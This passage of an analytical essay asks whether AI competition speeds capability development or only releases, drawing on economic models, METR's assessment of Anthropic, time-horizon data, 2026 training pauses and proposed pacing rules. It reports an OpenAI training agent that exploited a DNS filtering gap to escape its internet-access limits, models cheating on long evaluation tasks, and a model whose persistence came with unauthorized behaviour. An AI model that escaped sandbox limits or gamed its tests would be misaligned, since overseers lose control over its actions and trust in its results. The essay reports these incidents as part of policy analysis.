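Here T is the number of months and x is the percentage of compute spent on research. Halving that percentage from 50 to 25 delays arrival by only about four months, mainly because compute keeps growing in the meantime. For the period to last 69 months, laboratories would have to cut research to about 0.06 percent of their compute. The common rule is therefore close to a halt in research. In the model, laboratories lose little by halting because they discount the future by only 0.25 percent a month, while racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

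A common rule removes competition for the prize, but it also makes the laboratories take full account of the danger they create for one another, so the 51-month difference can't all be attributed to competition. Gan estimated that the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged across two ways of doing the calculation. That percentage applies only to risk, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 51 months come from the contest.

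Gan's model is still useful here because its speedup doesn't depend on cutting safety work. Safety's share of compute stays at 5 percent, and the compute for faster research is diverted from serving customers. A company could therefore keep all of its safety work and still bring capability forward. For the same reason, Gan predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, won't slow the race. The accord requires safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

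Gan's assumptions also suggest that a company might gain little speed by cutting safety. If it moved all of that 5 percent into research, its research compute would rise by a tenth. When training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase equals only about three weeks of growth, not counting any time saved by dropping safety work that delays training.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a fixed maximum. Safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end all their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can hold their capabilities at the level that safety knowledge allows. At intermediate levels of risk,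 both outcomes are possible.

Suppose the firms' capability starts level with safety knowledge, which improves at half the firms' maximum speed. Racing firms would then reach any later capability in half the time taken by firms that keep pace with safety knowledge. Restraint between the rivals would therefore delay the capability date a great deal, but both cases have the same two competitors, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of having a rival.

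An extension to the model adds a release lag. Each firm deploys new capabilities after a fixed delay, and until then they stay hidden and bring neither profit nor risk. A longer lag makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that secretly abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The lag can therefore affect how soon later capabilities exist. Competition can't change the lag in this model, so any change in the date a capability exists moves its release date by the same amount.

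*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead holds speed constant and lets two firms choose when to stop for good. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, they go at least as far as a firm with no rival would, and possibly further. In this model, competition doesn't bring forward anything a lone firm would have built, but it can add capabilities that a lone firm would never reach. For example, if a lone firm would stop after six years and two rivals after nine, the rivals would reach the capability of year five no sooner than the lone firm, but only they would reach that of year eight.

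### Which claim does each model support?

Few of these models fully support either claim. Several partly support the release claim because they show competition reducing caution, but most don't include a delay before release that competition could shorten. In the models that include a capability date, the results depend heavily on what the modeler assumed about speed.

| Model | Date it contains | Release claim | Capability claim |
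|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None | Supports less caution, but has no release lag | No support |
| Polborn | None | Supports looser restrictions, but has no release lag | No support |
| Askell and colleagues | None (verbal argument) | Supports less spending on safety | Assumes that other spending adds more to speed |
| Stafford and colleagues | When a state builds and uses the technology | Supports earlier use with less understanding | Knowledge doesn't arrive any faster |
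| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Expected arrival of AGI | Supports less safety, but not a shorter lag | Derives the shift in spending, but assumes that it buys speed |
| Abraham and colleagues | Number of rounds until AGI | Supports less work on reducing risk | Assumes no effect on the date |
| Gan | Months between two levels of AI | No support, since safety's share is fixed | Supports it, but takes the racing pace as an input |
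| Fudenberg and Koh, on choosing speed | When firms reach each capability | Lag is fixed | Shows that rivals may race or hold back |
| Fudenberg and Koh, on choosing when to stop | When firms stop developing | No release lag | Supports it only for capabilities a lone firm would never build |

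## Has capability progress sped up, or do releases only come sooner?

The formal models can't show how fast AI is progressing, because their results depend on what the modelers assumed about speed. Several measurements from 2026 suggest that AI was improving faster than before. But most public trend lines date each AI system by its release, so they can bend when developers change how long they wait before releasing a system, even if capabilities improve at a steady rate.

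### How a changing lag bends a trend line

A constant lag doesn't affect the slope. If every model reached the public six months after it first worked, the whole line would be six months late, but it would rise at the right speed. The slope changes only when the lag grows or shrinks:

apparent speed = true speed × (1 − rate at which the lag changes)

When the lag between building a model and releasing it shrinks, progress looks faster than it is. The exaggeration equals the fall in the lag divided by the time between releases. Suppose the lag falls from eight months to two between models released 24 months apart. The first model existed eight months before its release and the last one two months before, so they were built 30 months apart. The public sees 30 months of progress in 24, which makes steady progress look 25% faster than it is.

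When the lag between development and release grows, progress looks slower to the public than it is. If the true speed doubles in a year when the lag grows by three months, that year's releases cover only nine months of development, so the public sees progress at 1.5 times the old speed.

Shorter waits before release can't make progress look much faster for long, because the wait can't fall below zero. For steady progress to look twice as fast for a year, the wait would have to shrink by twelve months, and even GPT-4's was only about seven. In 2026, the public waited months for some of the strongest models, so release dates may have made that year's progress look slower than it was.

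### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Dating models by when a developer's own staff could first use them removes most of this distortion. METR could do that in its assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

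The main public measurement is the growth of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how such an index uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on a common scale, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To detect acceleration, an analyst fits two straight lines to the scores, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the second slope by the first.

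METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate.

METR's wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying analytical choices that interval does not cover. The result can depend heavily on the date chosen for the break. In April 2026, Anthropic calculated that growth had risen 1.86-fold if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28-fold if it came at the next version, Opus 4.6. With the later break, the second slope depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

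METR also had access to evidence that it could not publish. Overall, it judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This judgment concerns tasks with clear criteria for success, and METR was unsure how closely progress on them matched progress on less tidy work.

### A jump, a catch-up or a lasting change?

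A high average rate of progress over one year can come from a single jump or from a lasting speedup. Suppose models had been gaining 15 points a year. A one-time jump of 5 points brings every later milestone forward by four months. If the rate doubles instead, a milestone 30 points away arrives a year sooner, and one 60 points away arrives two years sooner.

Mowshowitz thought that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate. The internal models make that argument hard to maintain. By his account, adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. If the earlier figure were lower only because it was based on public releases, the formula would imply that the lag grew by about 1.3 months over the year. This check is rough because the earlier estimate also had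 less recent data.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination fitted well. In that version, Mythos brought a substantial jump, and the slope afterward was 1.63 times the slope before it. The chart has too few models to distinguish this reliably from a plain change of slope, but the two imply different dates for distant milestones.

Anthropic might also have been catching up with a speedup that had already happened elsewhere. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposed this after METR's assessment appeared, in a comment on an older thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On the ordinary ECI, the frontier began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. That speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.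 nostalgebraist suggested that large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speedups, with the effect reaching Anthropic a year later.

Progress that only lets a follower catch up doesn't bring the capability date forward. In an invented example, laboratory A gains 10 points a year until it doubles its pace to 20 in 2024. Laboratory B gains 11 points a year until it doubles its pace to 22 in 2025, and it eventually overtakes A. Someone who assessed only B would conclude that the pace of progress doubled in 2025. But A was already raising the frontier by 20 points a year, so when B takes the lead, the frontier's pace rises by only a tenth.

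When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If Anthropic's trend is unusual, 1.4 is probably the better guide to the whole industry. That would still mean nearly 17 months of progress at the old rate in one year.

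### How much of the speedup came from AI?

METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration began could still be right.

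When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it wrote that it could confidently attribute the early gains it had identified to human research. The people involved had confirmed in interviews that the AI models available at the time gave them no significant help.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much AI would have to help Anthropic's researchers to double the company's pace. Compute growth had not accelerated, so all of the extra speed had to come from better algorithms, which would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widened the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

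If researchers' work and compute for experiments matter about equally, the effective labor needed to speed up algorithmic progress through labor alone grows with the square of the speedup, so going two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas faster, so sustaining the new pace takes even more labor. Cotra roughly estimated a tenfold increase, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff had informally reported.

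That agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. Staff had earlier estimated a fourfold gain from Mythos, while an outside estimate was 1.6-fold. If they overstated their 12-fold gain in the same proportion, the actual gain was about fivefold. On Cotra's assumptions, that would make overall progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. METR's 80 percent share of a doubling would make progress 1.8 times as fast, so AI could plausibly have contributed that much, but these figures can't confirm that it did.

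In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also took the near doubling in the pace of progress as evidence against strong versions of the view that a shortage of compute for experiments limits progress. Research labor had accelerated while compute had not, and if the shortage strictly limited progress, the extra labor should have made little difference. The shortage could still limit progress later. Davidson thought that some of the speedup came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. This explanation has to account for more of the speedup if AI assistance contributed less.

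Outsiders can't check METR's reasons for giving AI so much of the credit, because Anthropic redacted them. A table in the assessment lists the kinds of evidence METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

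Anthropic's own statements show how much confidential evidence can change a reader's impression. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had significantly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

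### Are models completing longer tasks?

Time horizons give a second measure of progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update for public models, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Comparing this with earlier estimates can help show whether progress has accelerated. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives doubling times up to August 2025, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit as of October 2026.

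| Estimate | Doubling time | Speed compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 1.0× |
| 2024 | 185 days | 1.1× |
| 2025, up to August | 135 days | 1.6× |
| Models since 2023, as of October 2026 | 129 days | 1.6× |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days | 1.9× |

Progress on these tasks is clearly faster than its long-run rate, but much of the change came before October 2025, the start of the faster period in METR's comparison for Anthropic. The last two rows don't establish a further acceleration. The 95 percent confidence interval for the October estimate runs from 104 to 158 days, which includes 110. METR also added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, and a different mix of tasks can change the measured trend.

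Cheating makes it harder to measure how well models do long tasks. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes to be illegitimate on tasks from METR's previous set that would take a person more than eight hours. If models cheat more over time and graders miss it, measured time horizons will grow faster than the models' real abilities.

Because the update covers only public models, a growing release lag would make progress look slower than it was inside the laboratories. If the lag had grown by three months over the previous year, a public doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to an internal one of 2.7 months.

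Models were much weaker at tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its employees considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. Progress may therefore have brought forward the date when AI can do most of a researcher's coding much more than the date when it can decide which projects are worth pursuing.

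### Contrary evidence from Google and OpenAI

In its October 2026 safety report on its latest model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its own work, although AI was automating some components. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

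This is good evidence that writing more code with AI doesn't automatically speed up the whole process. It doesn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, because Anthropic may have adopted AI earlier, used better models or had fewer obstacles elsewhere in its research.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. He said it had also contributed to a faster launch schedule, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These are separate effects, since AI can help engineers prepare a launch without improving the model.

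Kavukcuoglu's remark may also be compatible with a steady index. If ideas were getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, and AI's help might only have kept it at the old pace. The acceleration may instead have begun after Google collected the data for its October report. An executive's interview isn't enough to show which explanation is right, and this one includes no measured speedup to compare with the report.

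In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that well-known charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compared the length of real research tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time with the lengths that forecasters had inferred from benchmarks. For September 1, an estimate that converts ECI scores into time horizons gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

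Such a difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much research AI can take over today, but a short time horizon doesn't by itself rule out fast growth. If real time horizons were always 133 times shorter than the benchmark estimates, both would double equally often. Naam's finding about growth is more relevant here: OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. Those four months count against a rapid acceleration in real work at OpenAI, but they are too short a period to establish a trend.

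Naam listed and answered three objections to his argument in an addendum. One is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This objection could weaken his largest ratios, which depend on converting ECI scores into hours, but it would not affect the minutes measured inside the companies.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and he called its redactions irresponsible. His evidence therefore can't rule out an acceleration that happened mainly at Anthropic. But it makes it riskier to assume that METR's finding applies to every company.

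The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible as written, for instance because a file is missing. If 15 percent of tasks are like this, a model has to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. If more than a fifth are impossible, no model can reach 80 percent at any task length. A few impossible tasks could therefore greatly shorten the measured time horizon. They would also make it a poor guide to growth, because a model could improve a lot on the feasible tasks while its 80 percent time horizon hardly changed.

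### Was competition the cause?

If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's own models improved faster, so earlier releases can't explain its whole trend. But many things could have caused the change in pace, and several of them grew at the same time. AI became much more useful for research. For example, Anthropic reported that models could reproduce the results of about 20 percent of the papers in one benchmark in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. Todd found that the revenue that pays for compute was growing faster each year. Rivalry probably intensified too, as Anthropic caught up with OpenAI.

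No frontier laboratory worked without rivals during this period, so nobody can say what one would have done. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterward. The table gives some invented possibilities for how fast it would have risen without competition:

| Growth without competition, before October 2025 | Growth without competition, afterward | What competition did |
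|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 29 points a year | Nothing |
| 7.5 points a year | 14.5 points a year | Doubled the pace in both periods |
| 15 points a year | 15 points a year | Caused the whole speedup after October 2025 |
| 7.5 points a year | 29 points a year | Doubled the pace at first, then stopped mattering |

All four rows fit the same trend line. In the second row, competition has a large effect throughout but causes none of the bend. In the fourth, progress speeds up just as competition stops making any difference. The trend line therefore can't show how much competition matters, whether it bends or stays straight.

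If METR is right that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster after October 2025, competition did not cause the bend by speeding up compute growth. But competition may have contributed to the spending that kept compute growing before and after the bend.

Competition could account for more than the 20 percent left after METR's 80 percent for AI assistance. Rivalry might have led Anthropic to give staff new models sooner or to use more chips to run them, and that earlier or additional help from AI would then be part of how competition sped up progress.

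Comparing Anthropic with Google doesn't isolate the effect of competition either, because both faced strong rivals. Anthropic apparently sped up, while Google reported that it had not. Competition was clearly not enough to double progress everywhere, but the difference between the two companies could come from their models, their staff or how they measured progress.

A better comparison would use a change in competition that AI progress did not cause. Suppose two firms lead in AI for weather forecasting and two others lead in AI for chip design. A court then bars one of the weather firms from research for a year because of an unrelated dispute. If the remaining weather firm's progress falls from 20 points a year to 15, while progress at the leading chip design firm falls from 20 to 18, the loss of a rival accounts for 3 of the 5 points the weather firm lost. This assumes that progress in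 both fields would have changed by the same amount without the court order. The estimate could still be wrong if engineers from the barred firm joined the remaining one and sped up its work.

The researchers would have to date each advance by when it first worked inside a laboratory. If they used release dates instead, a firm that delayed its releases after losing its rival would seem to have become slower at building models. They could reasonably adjust for chip prices if the court order didn't affect those prices, but adjusting for each firm's compute would remove any effect that competition had by attracting money for chips.

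Even a firm with no direct rival may learn from other companies' papers and released models. A study of individual firms could therefore miss how competition speeds up the industry as a whole, or count a follower's catching up as a capability arriving earlier. The study would need to track the best model in each field as well as each firm's progress.

Researchers could run a smaller study using companies' internal records. Anthropic, for example, showed METR forecasts of a future model's scores. If a laboratory had made such forecasts shortly before a rival's surprise launch, researchers could check whether its next models arrived earlier than planned, and repeat this for many launches. They would also need to know whether the laboratory had responded by moving staff or chips from safety work. Anthropic agreed to let METR examine how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety,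 but dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

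## Which delays move the capability date, and which only the release date?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to delay some of their work while competing hard with each other. The effect of such a delay depends on the step it interrupts. Holding back a finished model delays only its release, while pausing training delays the model itself, at least at that company. A developer can also keep a finished model out of its AI research, which may delay the successor it would have helped build.

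### Finished models that waited

On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior.

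The persistence existed before the announcement, so the delay moved only the date when customers could use it. This is less clear for the slightly different ability to complete long tasks without overstepping instructions. If OpenAI had to train the model further to achieve that, the ability didn't exist yet in September, and part of the delay was development.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models in the autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model too. Unlike a pause in general release, a delay in internal deployment means staff get the model's help with research later.

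The US government's restrictions earlier in the year also mostly affected releases. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks under those restrictions, according to Fortune (2026).

### Pauses in training

OpenAI's first slowdown combined both kinds of delay. On August 7, the company said it was pausing some work and slowing down Astra, which might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On August 18, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, citing this risk and the Hugging Face break-in. It also moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

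By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it within days. Most of Astra's hacking ability had probably existed since early August, so roughly the last month of that wait was release lag.

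The pause in reinforcement learning could delay later models but not remove abilities that OpenAI already had. Days after Astra's release, the company revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

OpenAI's next pause ran from September 20 to October 1. The fullest account of its cause is *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. During training, an AI agent searching for information exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

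OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest models and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers carried on as before. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

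This pause lasted 11 days, but it may have delayed the affected model by longer than that. OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the agent had escaped, and planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on task. If the abandoned run had been going for 20 days and none of its results were reusable, the model would be delayed by 31 days. If OpenAI could restart from a recent copy of the model, the delay would be close to 11 days.

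In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times reported that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

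Starting a training run six weeks late can delay the model by less than six weeks. Suppose the run uses whatever chips the company has when the run begins, and the company's computing power grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on computing power has. After six weeks the company has about 17 percent more chips, so a run that would have taken 100 days takes about 85. The model arrives 27 days late instead of 42.

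A company can also keep using its chips during a delay. Archimedes, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic was just following its normal cycle, in which it had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on their later training. If so, its existing models would improve sooner while the next one was delayed. Another commenter, Jacob Young, thought someone inside the company would expose a delay that was only a cover for racing ahead.

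### Keeping a new model out of research

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei described this as a first small step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the offer extremely weak. He supposed that Anthropic would become unable to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. He called this calculation optimistic because it assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that six generations remain.

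Progress will continue during the waits, because researchers can still use the previous model. What they lose is only the extra help that the new model would have given them:

days lost per model = length of wait × (1 − pace with the old model ÷ pace with the new one)

If the new model would make research 20 percent faster than the old one does, a 14-day wait costs a little over two days. The table adds up the loss over Häggström's six generations, for Anthropic's wait and for a longer one of 60 days:

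| How much faster research goes with each new model | Total delay with 14-day waits | Total delay with 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 14 days | 60 days |
| 50% faster | 28 days | 120 days |
| Twice as fast | 42 days | 180 days |
| Research stops without the new model | 84 days | 360 days |

A more detailed simulation produced similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waits to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They also say the effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one.

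Even these figures may overstate the effect of the 14-day wait, since a company might not have used the model for research immediately. If safety tests would have kept it from researchers for three weeks, a 14-day ban that runs alongside the tests adds no delay. The ban also covers only research aimed at capabilities. Staff can use the new model from day one to improve monitoring or fix software, and some of that work could speed up development of the next model.

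### One company's date or the world's?

A delay at one company moves the world's capability date only if that company would have been first. Even then, the delay matters only until the next company arrives. If nobody else changes their plans:

change in the world's date = the leader's delay or its lead, whichever is shorter

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a six-week delay holds up an Anthropic model with a new capability. If Anthropic would have reached that capability three months before anyone else, the date it is first reached moves back by the full six weeks. If OpenAI was only two weeks behind, the date moves back by two weeks, and OpenAI gets there first. If Anthropic was behind OpenAI, the delay doesn't change the date.

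The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's pauses. An 11-day delay by a company with even a modest lead would have pushed back the world's date by the full 11 days. But outsiders don't know who was ahead in September, because both companies had unreleased models, and the leader may differ from one ability to another. The waits of 2026 certainly moved some dates inside the companies that chose them, but they could have moved the world's dates by anywhere from zero to several weeks.

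Delays at two companies can together postpone the world's date by much more than the sum of their separate effects. If Anthropic leads OpenAI by two weeks, a six-week delay at OpenAI alone doesn't change the world's date, and a six-week delay at Anthropic alone postpones it by two weeks. If both delay by six weeks, the world's date is six weeks later.

That is a good reason for companies to want a coordinated slowdown, even apart from the commercial cost of slowing alone. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Siddiqui noted that agreement could be hard to reach. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need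 government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for combining collective action among laboratories with government measures that change their incentives.

### What would the proposed rules control?

People who call for "pacing the frontier" mean different things by it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed, which concerns the capability date. In September, Amodei wanted companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He said pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard the models, with outside evaluators confirming this, and did not mean halting training. A company could take that time before training, during it or just before release, and the choice would affect the capability and release dates differently.

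His more specific November proposal would bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The rule would delay the next model's capability date. It would not directly affect the release of the new model, which a company could sell during the wait.

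Besides continuing its research with the previous model, a racing company could train models in small steps, so that none had "significantly greater" capabilities than the last. Regulators could counter this by comparing each model with the best one that had already completed a wait. They would also have to define when training ends, or a company could use an unfinished model for research and never declare it complete.

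Patel supports the waiting period but wants the model to be publicly available throughout it. Under his proposal, no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. He argues that this would help companies improve alignment through experience, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, and keep power from concentrating inside the leading company. A company could also meet the requirement by releasing a safer sibling model. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research if Fable had been available to the public. Patel would also allow public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them for that work during the wait.

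This amendment would control both dates, but it would also give companies a reason to shorten safety testing. Suppose a model needs 60 days of tests before release. The company's researchers can then start using it for AI development on day 150, 90 days after the tests end. If the company cuts the tests to 10 days, they can start on day 100. Under Amodei's version, the 90-day wait would start when training ends and finish on day 90 in either case, so the company could test during the wait without delaying the research.

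Patel said that developers should still take the time to make their models safe and build safeguards against misuse. His rule would work as intended only if someone checked that they did. The checker would also need to define what counts as a public release, because a company could offer its best model at a price so high that almost no one would use it.

Brinton proposed a simpler rule with no minimum wait, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research. A racing company could release its model and start using it for research the same day, so the public would get models sooner and research would lose little or no time. If the company instead kept releasing models about two months after its staff would otherwise have had them, its researchers would always be using models about two months old, much as they would under a 60-day wait. Brinton acknowledged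 that the rule would not be enough on its own to pace AI, but thought it would preserve the companies' revenue and the US lead over China.

Rules that require government approval before release mainly delay the release date. Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the White House had a plan in August to vet frontier models before companies release them widely. Some bills in Congress would require approval. A company that fails to get it could still use the model itself. The public would wait longer, but the company's research would slow only if the lost revenue would have bought more compute.

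METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already explained why this approach suits other products better. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys work because the main danger is to the consumer, who has no access until the product goes on sale. An AI model can do damage while only its developer is using it. An approval rule that also applied to internal use could cover that danger, but it would then affect the capability date of the next model.

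Amodei's plan also includes a power that could delay either date. He called for "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The Decoder reported that Anthropic's proposed federal framework also includes authority to block risky models. Blocking a model's release after it passes the threshold delays only the release date, because the capability already exists. To delay the capability date, regulators would have to stop training before the model reaches the threshold, which means predicting what a run will produce or testing the model repeatedly during training.

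| Rule | Date it mainly controls | How a racing company could comply and lose little time |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60 to 90-day wait | When the next model exists | Do research with the previous model, or train in small steps |
| Patel's 90 days of public use | When the public gets this model, and when the next one exists | Cut safety tests to start the 90 days sooner |
| Brinton's rule on released models | When the public gets each model | Release each model on the day research with it begins |
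| Approval before release | When the public gets each model | Keep unapproved models for internal research |
| Blocking training at a threshold | When a model above the threshold exists | Keep its scores just below the threshold on the official tests |

### Would China use the time?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out slowing down in September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Axios reported. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. Later that month, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had just agreed to share information about AI dangers.

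Bessent's objection applies mostly to measures that move the capability date. If an American company delays the release of a finished model, the United States still has the model, and Chinese developers can't train their own models on its answers. Pausing training, or waiting to use a model for research, gives Chinese developers time to catch up.

How long the United States can delay without falling behind depends on its lead. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead, or nearly a quarter of a six-month one. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimated for a 60-day wait would use up just over two-thirds of a six-month lead. Bessent's argument is therefore weak against a single short delay, but it gets stronger as delays add up.

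This question is hardest to answer for the slowdown Amodei wanted. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock pointed out that his waiting period would gain only a few months. A slowdown of a year or two would probably use up the whole American lead unless China also slowed or export controls on chips lengthened the lead. Amodei's plan includes seeking coordination with China and keeping those controls.

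In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) agreed that the lead was too short but reached the opposite conclusion to Bessent's. He argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which probably requires an international agreement. He wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he thought the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

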